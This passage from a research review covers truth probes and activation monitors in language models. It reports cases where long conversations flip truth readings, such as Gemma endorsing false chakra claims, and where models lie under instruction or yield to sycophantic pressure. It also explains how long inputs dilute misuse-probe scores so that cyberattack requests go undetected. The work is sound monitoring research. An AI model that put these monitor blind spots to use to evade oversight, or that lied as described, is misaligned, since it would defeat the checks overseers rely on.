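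Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the overlap by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelled with their real answers. A probe that tracks the expected answer fails on half of this data. They used a second probe, trained on this data, for the rest of their truth measurements.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The first long conversation came from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024). Shanahan, who is also one of Lampinen's co-authors, talked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus for 49 turns in March 2024. He began by telling Claude that no one would see its reply if it whispered, and asking for a story about its situation. After that, Claude was willing to discuss its own possible consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues used part of this exchange. Their second conversation was a script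 written by Google's Gemini, in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. They renamed the chatbot Gemma and presented its lines to the Gemma model as the model's own earlier replies.

In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed positive, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's answers to the same questions, measured separately, moved in a similar way:

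| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma's answers flipped along with the readings. Because the questions are balanced, Gemma would have scored about 50 percent, rather than 0, if the conversation had only made it more inclined to agree. To get every question wrong, it had to tell the questions apart and choose the false answer each time. The consciousness result is less clear, since Gemma got more than a third of those questions right and the correct answers are more debatable. The researchers counted it as factual for the model to deny having qualia. They included the chakras script partly to have a case with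 less ambiguous answers.

A monitor designed to raise an alarm when the model represents its own statement as false would not have raised one while Gemma endorsed false claims about chakras. The conversation about consciousness also somewhat lowered the scores of all answers, including true ones. The margin cancels this shift, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could raise false alarms because of it.

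The general questions may look more stable than they are, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified unseen general questions after these same conversations. The choice probably matters little, however, since the general questions kept their advantage over the topic questions at every layer where truth was readable. Results were also similar in both conversations with the first probe, which was trained without opposite-day examples.

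### Why the second probe can still flip

Jayabahu's argument also applies here. On opposite day, the character that Gemma plays knows the real answer and says something else as part of a game. The character's beliefs therefore match the truth in all of the second probe's training data, and the probe could be detecting either. The two differ in the chakras conversation, where the character appears to mean what it says.

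An experiment with short prompts suggests that this kind of training can still produce a probe that tracks the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on simple true and false statements and on questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. In one test, they told the model to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked the true answers above the false ones every time.

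They also gave models 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They placed both the true answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt, so the probe could not infer the label from the prompt alone. Their probe's AUROC was 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on all three models they tested, including Gemma 3 27B. A similar probe trained without the forced wrong answers scored 0.885 on Llama. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it, that similar probe's score dropped to 0.105, while their probe scored 1.000.

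So truth appears to stay readable in the same Gemma model under a false persona but not after a conversation about chakras. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Von Klinski and colleagues set up each persona with a short instruction and asked a single question, so the model had no history of speaking in character. They took their readings at the marker that ends the model's turn, after a full sentence, rather than at the word "Yes" or "No". They also trained their probe on different topics. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would directly test whether the conversation or the probe makes the difference.

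### What it takes to flip a reading

The original conversations contained other models' words, so Gemma might have been reacting to unfamiliar text. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages and changing them only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin on consciousness questions flipped much as before, so replaying a script seems to be a reasonable substitute for a real conversation, at least in this case.

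In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's margin began to swing back and forth depending on which side it was playing. A gradual effect of length can't explain these reversals, because the text before the question kept getting longer. The researchers take the reversals as evidence that Gemma adapts to a role rather than changing its beliefs, but probe readings alone are not enough to support that interpretation.

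Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained it. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun left the margins almost unchanged. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations had. Strange claims in the context are evidently not enough to cause the larger shifts. The researchers suggest that the explicit fictional frame kept the margins stable, but each story also took only one exchange, while the conversations built up over many. A long conversation about an openly fictional character would help separate these explanations.

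The shift is also partly reversible. The researchers added one turn to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. The scripted reply criticises the earlier claims. Adding this turn moved the topic margin a long way back towards the correct side, but did not make it reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions shrank, even though Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. The margin can therefore shrink with almost no change in the model's behaviour.

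### Other models and an unsupervised probe

Within the Gemma 3 family, the flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change on the topic questions. Larger models may reorganise their representations more, or the smallest model may just make less use of a long conversation.

Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversals for both truth and ethics, with more noise. It could not be used to test the longer conversations, because it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, which left no dependable initial reading that could flip. The evidence for flips in long conversations therefore comes from one model family and a handful of scripts. It also covers only truth, because the researchers tested ethics on opposite day but not in the consciousness or chakras conversations.

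They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues that finds directions without labels. They ran it 100 times on Gemma and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified at least 90 percent of unseen general questions correctly at turn 0. After the conversations, most of these directions were near or below chance on topic questions. Many also did worse than chance on general questions, which made them less reliable than the supervised probes, which had continued to classify those questions correctly.

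### Does the probe follow the answer?

When a truth probe's readings flip along with a model's answers, the probe may partly be measuring which answer the model has settled on. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined this possibility in short exchanges about trivia. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, froze it, and applied it to the model's second answer after the user had replied.

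The user's replies separated attitude from content. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, and its answers then changed as follows:

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer, without a challenge | 57 | 10 |
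| States a wrong answer, without a challenge | 1 | 77 |

When the user only objected, the model abandoned many correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. It made most of its corrections when the user supplied the right answer.

When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on questions left out of its training fell from 0.848 to 0.649. When the user merely asked again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is harder to reconcile with a measure of truth. The estimate also rose when the model repeated its answer word for word. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps. Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise with cleaned-up answers, but the pattern did not hold on unseen questions in four other models, so it is not a general property of truth probes.

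The same exchanges contain evidence that the correct answer remained partly available. Tran asked Qwen2.5 7B whether its own latest answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones as well after persuasion (0.862) as before (0.852). When the user had talked the model out of a correct answer, the probability fell by 0.85 on average. The model would thus repeat the user's wrong answer and then rate it as false. Gemma, by contrast, gave only wrong answers to direct questions about chakras, so finding any correct answers it still represented would require a different measurement.

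### Steering before and after a conversation

The readings in Gemma don't show that the truth direction affects what the model says. Lampinen and colleagues took them at the answer token, when the answer was already in place, so they couldn't easily test whether the direction had helped to produce it. For their steering test, they used the token just before the answer instead. They fitted a direction that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes", using general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and then pushed the activations along that direction.

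The push made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to both the consciousness and the chakras questions when no conversation came before them. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, it made "yes" more likely, much as it had without a conversation.

The frozen truth probe had flipped in both conversations, but the effect of steering reversed in only one. A flipped reading is therefore not a reliable sign that steering will have the reverse effect, and a successful steering test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same effect in another. The experiment used a different direction at a different token, so it can't establish what the main truth direction does, but it shows that an intervention designed on short prompts can have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation.

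### Changes in what models say and do

The Gemma conversations are extreme, since few users will lead a chatbot to declare itself a god. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested six models from 2025 during more ordinary activities. They measured only outputs, so their results concern behaviour and not internal representations. Each model answered a set of questions, completed a task that filled its context with text, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers counted how often its stated position changed. They also gave the models practical tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, and had GPT-5-mini judge which position each choice implied.

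In the debates, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. In the other two tasks, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political topics on the web, and the questions came from political surveys. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
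|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Some answers would change anyway if the model were asked again. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its stated positions after research, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of the 13.5 percent that changed after reading. Its actions changed about equally often after both tasks, which could reflect measurement noise as much as the influence of the texts.

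The debate figures probably overstate how easily these models change their positions in general. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model accepted and the other refused. Many of the moral and political questions also have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position after reading an argument has not necessarily made a mistake. On the chakras questions, by contrast, Gemma moved from mostly correct answers to entirely false ones.

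When one model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude over ten rounds, the target's stated positions changed mostly early on, but its actions kept shifting as the conversation continued. In the reading task, longer excerpts from conservative books generally produced larger shifts, while any shift from progressive books tended to appear early. Most of the models initially leaned progressive on the survey questions, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

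Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question to test whether particular passages caused the changes. With 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its stated position in 90 percent of cases after conservative texts. After progressive texts, it did so in 53 percent of cases, down from 73 percent with ten sentences masked. DeepSeek V3.1 showed no consistent pattern. The researchers infer that the general framing of a long text matters more than its specific facts. However, their method selects sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could miss a passage that is relevant to a question but not similar to it.

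## What happens inside the model when a representation flips?

The conversation experiments compared readings from before and after a flip, so they show that the representation flipped but not how. To find the mechanism, researchers have followed a model's activations from layer to layer while it computes a single answer. Instead of long conversations, they mostly study a simpler case in which they instruct the model to answer true/false questions wrongly.

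### Honest and lying runs compared

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same statements with an instruction to be honest and with one to lie. For each instruction, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones at each layer, and defined the factuality direction as the vector from the false average to the true average. They compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

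In the earliest layers, the honest and lying activations largely overlap. True and false statements then separate into clusters, and the directions that separate them under the honest and lying instructions are roughly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the lying direction rotates away from the honest one, past a right angle, until the two are nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model first retrieving the fact and then transforming it to comply with the instruction.

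They measured the turn with a single number,

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the cosine at a layer in the first half of the model and cⱼ the cosine at a layer in the second half. It is 0 if the directions never turn apart and 2 if they go from fully aligned to fully opposite.

The researchers tested 156 wordings of the instruction to lie, as well as three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, they told the model to agree with a user who states a wrong opinion. In the spatial perspective task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model must say which side the plant is on for Bob. This task involves no lying, and the relevant direction is left versus right. The third task, hallucination, was the negative control. It compared questions the model reliably answers correctly with questions it reliably gets wrong, for which it should have no known fact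 to transform.

| Task | Wordings analysed | Average r | Probability of so large a value with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The result is clear for lying and the spatial task. An r of 1.447 means that the cosine fell on average to −0.45 or lower, an angle of at least 117 degrees. At that angle, a probe trained on honest runs and then frozen would rank true and false statements in the wrong order. For sycophancy, shuffled labels often produce values just as large, so the evidence comes from the layer-by-layer plots, not from this test.

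The negative control, hallucination, is also imperfect. Noise alone makes r positive, because r is the largest drop among many pairs of layers, but hallucination scored higher than shuffled labels can explain. Yang and colleagues argue that the cosine means little here because the activations form curves instead of two clusters along a line. The six wordings that failed to make Llama lie still averaged an r of 1.03, so a moderately high value doesn't show that a model lied.

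The same turn appeared when no one told the model to lie, such as when it played a salesperson with an incentive to overstate a product's quality. The researchers also followed individual runs through the layers and trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. Its accuracy was 90 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and 77 percent on wordings it had not seen. When Llama was supposed to lie but told the truth, its activations still resembled those of the lying runs along the direction that separates the two instructions. A monitor reading that direction would therefore detect the instruction whether or not the model had followed it.

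### The attention heads involved

Each layer has several attention heads, which independently move information between tokens. To find the heads responsible for lying, Yang and colleagues averaged each head's output over lying runs and inserted the average into honest runs, a technique called activation patching. They used 20 wordings of the instruction to lie, with up to 100 examples each.

Most heads had little or no effect on the answer when patched alone. The few with a large effect were mainly in layers 13 to 15. The researchers then patched the most influential heads together, adding them one at a time up to 30. A few heads produced most of the shift towards the false answer, and the rotation in the patched runs grew with that shift. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing.

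Yang and colleagues claim only that the rotation and the lie have some common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. Patching a head could rotate the factuality direction and change the answer by separate routes. Showing that the rotation itself matters would require rotating the direction while leaving everything else unchanged, or patching the heads while holding the direction fixed. The directions start to diverge at about layer 9, so the patched heads, which are in layers 13 to 15, may account for most of the rotation but cannot have started it.

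In an earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama 2 70B. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also classified lying runs with up to 90 percent accuracy. After about layer 23, accuracy fell to as low as 10 percent, and the honest and lying probes pointed in opposite directions.

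Campbell and colleagues patched activations from honest runs into lying ones. Replacing the outputs of all the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 percent. They then patched only 46 heads, 0.9 percent of the model's total, and the lying model answered 83 percent of science questions correctly, compared with 96 percent for an honest run. On five other topics, it answered 40 to 72 percent correctly, although the researchers had chosen the heads using only 50 science questions.

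They suggest that a representation of truth that doesn't depend on context should be found in the earlier layers. This would be useful for monitoring, but the conversation results offer little support for it. In Gemma 3 27B, Lampinen and colleagues could not read truth reliably before about layers 24 to 26, and by then the representation had already flipped for the topic questions. An earlier, correct stage might still exist at the question's tokens, but they took readings only at the answer, after the conversation had already influenced those tokens.

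### Turning a direction or adding to it

A turning direction doesn't have to mean that the model has overwritten the fact. Adding a second component to the activation can produce the same picture. Suppose the activation for a statement is

h = μ + τt + yu

where μ and τ are the average and the truth value, as in the formula for negated statements, and y is +1 if the model is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". The vector t carries the fact and u carries the answer. In honest runs y equals τ, so the factuality direction is 2(t + u). In lying runs y is the opposite of τ, which gives 2(t − u). If t and u are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

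(|t|² − |u|²) / (|t|² + |u|²)

The cosine is 1 when the answer component u is absent, 0 when u and t are equally long, and close to −1 when u is much longer. For a cosine of −0.45, u must be about 1.6 times as long as t. The measured direction would then turn by 117 degrees even though t did not change.

This is an inference from how the measure works, and Yang and colleagues' cosines can neither confirm nor exclude it. But it fits Jayabahu's result that a probe trained on both honest and deceptive trials could still read the true bit in a lying model's last layer, since such a probe can learn to ignore u.

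### Measurements with sparse autoencoders

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the change. They told Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to be truthful or deceptive, or gave them a neutral instruction, and recorded the activations just before the answer. Llama's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97 percent under the truthful instruction to 10 percent under the deceptive one.

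At each layer, the researchers averaged every feature's activity over the whole dataset under each instruction. They then compared the instructions by the distance between their averages, the cosine between those averages, and the share of active features in common. The truthful and neutral instructions gave nearly the same result throughout, with cosines above 0.95 and more than 80 percent of active features in common. Under the deceptive instruction, the cosine and the share of common features dropped sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama. The difference was greatest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

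These averages do not show whether the representation of truth flipped, because they combine true and false statements. If the two groups exchanged their activations, the averages would hardly change. The measurements detect the deceptive instruction, much like the direction in Yang and colleagues' experiment that separated the two instructions regardless of the model's answer. The same applies to the individual features that Long and colleagues describe as flipping. For example, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction.

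Long and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the answer the model had been told to give, and these worked under all three instructions. They infer that the model keeps the fact and changes only its choice of answer in later layers. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so, as on Jayabahu's ally trials, truth and the instructed answer can't be separated. Their results are consistent with the model keeping the fact but can't establish that it does, and they did no patching to test this. Their finding that the instruction has large effects in the middle layers is more solid. Yang and colleagues also found large effects in roughly the same layers of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

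### New meanings learned from context

In these experiments one sentence of instruction was enough. A conversation usually works more gradually. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) had already shown that accumulating text can reorganise how a model represents words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they generated a long sequence by stepping from each word to a random neighbour, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict a valid next word.

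To test whether the model's activations came to reflect the grid, the researchers averaged the activations for each word and computed the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy fell as the sequence grew, and a two-dimensional plot of the averages began to look like the grid. Accuracy started to climb steeply shortly after the energy reached its minimum, so Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

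A model can act on a meaning from the context while still representing the ordinary meaning more strongly. In one experiment, the context used the days of the week in a scrambled order. The two main axes of variation in the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still followed the new order when it had enough context.

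A later ICLR blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, casts doubt on whether the model uses the grid-like arrangement and offers a simpler mechanism. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token, and others use it to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. Together they form an induction circuit, which predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" before. Because consecutive words in the text are always neighbours on the grid, this rule gives valid answers without a map of the grid.

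Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid pattern visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the pattern. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Copying could produce the pattern by itself, since a grid appears when random vectors are mixed just once with their neighbours' vectors. But copying does not explain why the pattern takes so long to emerge, since the copying heads are active from the start.

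In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the grid for other tasks. They reproduced the reorganisation in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, then gave the models examples of a rule such as "map each word to the one two steps below it". On the four-by-four grid, accuracy reached only about 40 percent. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the original sequence. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a probe can decode them but the model does not use them for the task.

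Context may also change activations in more than one way. According to *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the path of activations from token to token becomes straighter as context builds up in ordinary text and grid tasks, but measuring straightness misses the changes when a model learns a task from a few examples.

### Context as evidence

A different approach is to predict how much context it takes to change a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the text as evidence about which concept applies, for example which persona the model should play. In Bayesian terms, the model starts with some prior odds in favour of a persona, and each example consistent with that persona raises them. Steering adds to the odds directly. Their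 formula is

log o = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds of the persona, its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The constant b is the log odds before any examples or steering, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count. The exponent α makes later examples count less than earlier ones. The strength of the steering is m, and a sets how strongly the model responds to it.

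This example uses the invented values b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and a = 1.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability of persona | Log odds, steering m = 1 | Probability of persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 4.5 | 99% |

Going from 4 examples to 16 adds 1.5 × (4 − 2) = 3 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and takes the probability from 4.7 to 50 percent. The evidence accumulates smoothly, but the behaviour changes abruptly around the point where the log odds cross zero. Setting the formula to zero gives the number of examples needed:

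N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This is 16 without steering and 9 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that finds life meaningless. They put up to 128 questions with persona-consistent answers before a new question and steered the model at various strengths. For strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. This tests only interpolation, because the researchers fitted the constants to each persona's own data. The formula describes averages rather than individual answers, and it fails under very strong steering, which pushes the model towards answering at random.

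### Why only some answers flip

These accounts were not designed to explain the Gemma conversations, so applying them there is inference. A rotation of the whole truth direction is a good candidate explanation for opposite day, when the readings for general facts flipped. It cannot explain the chakras conversation, because those readings did not flip there. A growing answer component could in principle explain a selective flip, because it would reverse only for questions whose answers changed. But Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day examples so that it would ignore the expected answer.

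Treating context as evidence explains the selectivity of the answers more naturally. If c is a mystical chatbot and c′ the usual assistant, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = P(answer | c) p(c) + P(answer | c′) p(c′)

where p(c) and p(c′) are the probabilities of the two characters given the conversation. Both characters would say that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, so that answer stays the same however likely the mystic becomes. They disagree about chakras, so those answers change. On opposite day, the character reverses everything and all the answers change.

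But this explains Gemma's answers, not why a truth probe's readings should change with them. The formula also contains only a count of examples, which can't go down, while Gemma's readings swung back and forth when it played both sides of an argument. A fuller version would need to represent whose turn it is to speak. In the formula, a given steering push always moves the odds in the same direction, but after the chakras conversation, a push towards "yes" made Gemma answer "no" more often. This doesn't directly refute the formula, because Bigelow and colleagues steered along persona directions, while Lampinen and colleagues steered along a direction for "yes" answers.

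A mechanism that works on individual statements would more directly explain why only some readings change. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and tested whether the representation of a related statement later in the text moved too. Their results suggest that models partly use these directions to draw inferences from the text. Gemma's earlier claims about chakras could therefore act as premises that shift the readings for related questions but not for unrelated ones. The separation between related and unrelated questions is imperfect, since the study also found that context often affected the readings even when it should have had no bearing on a statement's truth.

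The false claims in the story about the sun barely changed Gemma's readings, so premises can't be the whole explanation either, unless claims have less effect when the model presents them as fiction.

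## Why do readings fitted on short texts fail on long ones?

In the Gemma conversations, content rather than length caused the flips, but length also causes failures, for two reasons. First, a monitor has to combine the scores of thousands of tokens into one result, and a rule that works on a short text can lose the signal in a long one, even though nothing has changed inside the model. Second, the activations themselves may change as text accumulates, so that a probe or sparse autoencoder is applied to activations unlike those in its training data.

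### Combining the scores of many tokens

Most of the probes in the earlier experiments took one reading at a chosen token. A monitor for misuse can't choose the token in advance, because a harmful request may appear anywhere in the input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked on this problem at Google DeepMind. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a layer in the middle of the model. The simplest one scores every token and takes the average:

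S = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and hⱼ is the activation at the j-th token. The probe raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold.

The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on short inputs. To build long test inputs, they combined each harmful request with code from public repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built the harmless long inputs in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The averaging probe missed 13.69 percent of the attacks in short inputs and 99.13 percent of those in long ones.

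Simple arithmetic can produce a failure of this size. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores +5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A request of 100 tokens has an average of 5 by itself. With 900 tokens of code around it, the average is

(100 × 5 − 900 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.4

and the alarm is lost, although no token's representation has changed. The average drops below zero as soon as there are more than 500 tokens of code.

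An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one whose weights also depend on the activations, so it can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight. This lets it handle longer inputs, but it can still fail when they are long enough. In the example, to keep the average above zero, harmful tokens need more than 1.8 times the weight of ordinary ones among 900 tokens of code, and more than 1,800 times among 900,000. Training on short inputs does little to produce so large a ratio. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probe missed 9.98 percent of attacks in short inputs and 87.88 percent in long ones. The same kind of probe did as well as any other they tried on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution, so its weakness depends on the change of distribution.

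One remedy is to train on long inputs, which cut the attention probe's misses on them to 1.34 percent but made training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

The other remedy is to change how the probe combines scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) describes a probe that averages the scores in every window of a fixed length and reports the highest average. In the example above, a ten-token window inside the harmful request averages 5 however much code surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues later combined this method with attention weights inside each ten-token window. The resulting probe missed 3.03 percent of the attacks in long inputs, though it had not been trained on any long inputs.

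The table gives results for seven of their probes. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns concern conversations of several turns.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
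| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
| Attention, highest window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Attention, highest token | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 2.70 | 70.49 |
| Trained and tested on highest token | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |

Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms on long texts, because a longer text offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of at least one, but a text of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 percent chance. The probes that reported their highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long inputs but also raised alarms on 44 to 82 percent of the harmless ones. Averaging scores over ten-token windows before taking the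 maximum filters out isolated high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a softer rule, a weighted average of the windows that gives high-scoring ones more weight. However, enough ordinary windows can still dilute the high scores in any weighted average.

The 3.03 percent figure also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on short inputs, treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack. When they weighted misses a fifth as heavily, the same type of probe missed 9.96 percent of attacks in long inputs, while its false alarm rate there fell from 1.23 to 0.37 percent.

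### Did the activations change too?

The first two rows of the table come close to a controlled experiment. The researchers trained both probes' weights the same way, on short inputs with a plain average. The second probe differs only at test time, when it keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token and uses the highest value reached as the score. Misses on long inputs fell from 99.13 to 1.73 percent. If the activations of the harmful requests had changed so much that the probe could no longer read them, a new rule for combining scores would not have let the probe detect those requests. False alarms rose from 0.5 to 13.55 percent, so some of the gain, but not most of it, came from flagging inputs more readily.

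Attention draws only on earlier text, so when the request comes first, the code after it doesn't change the request's activations or scores. The miss rate was 99 percent over all three placements, so it was very likely high when the request came first too. For those inputs, the loss must come from the averaging.

When the request follows the code, the code could change the request's activations, and the experiment can't rule this out. A direct test would compare the request's token scores with and without the preceding code. This test would take little compute and would separate the two causes for any probe.

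### Attacks and traits spread over many tokens

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that start with harmless or ambiguous questions about computer security and gradually become openly malicious. The sliding-window probe missed 26.25 percent of these, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29.34 percent. The two probes with the fewest misses raised alarms on more than 70 percent of harmless security conversations, which makes them unusable as monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the conversations itself, also made many errors. It missed 13.51 percent and wrongly flagged 19.67 percent.

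A likely reason is that the evidence is spread out. If a question is harmful only because of what the user asked three turns earlier, a ten-token window may contain no sign of harm unless the model's representations of those tokens already include the earlier intent. But only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so the failure may be due more to a shortage of examples than to a limit of probes.

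Averaging works better for some properties. Suppose a writing style adds 0.2 to every token's score, while word choice moves each score up or down by about 2. The style is almost impossible to detect from a single token. Averaging over 400 tokens shrinks the noise to about 0.1, if it is independent from token to token, and the style becomes detectable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a whole conversation turn in Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, the model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to puzzles of this kind, while an ordinary autoencoder's features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers picked their examples by hand to illustrate such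 contrasts.

Their measurements also show that an autoencoder trained on one unit of text works poorly on another. Their error measure is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an output of all zeros. On turn averages, the autoencoder trained on turn averages had an error of 0.097, and the one trained on single tokens had an error of 0.355. On single tokens, the autoencoder trained on turn averages had an error of 1.799, which is worse than outputting all zeros.

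### How activations change as text accumulates

The second possible cause of failure lies in the activations. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how activations change with position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using documents from the Pile, a large public text collection.

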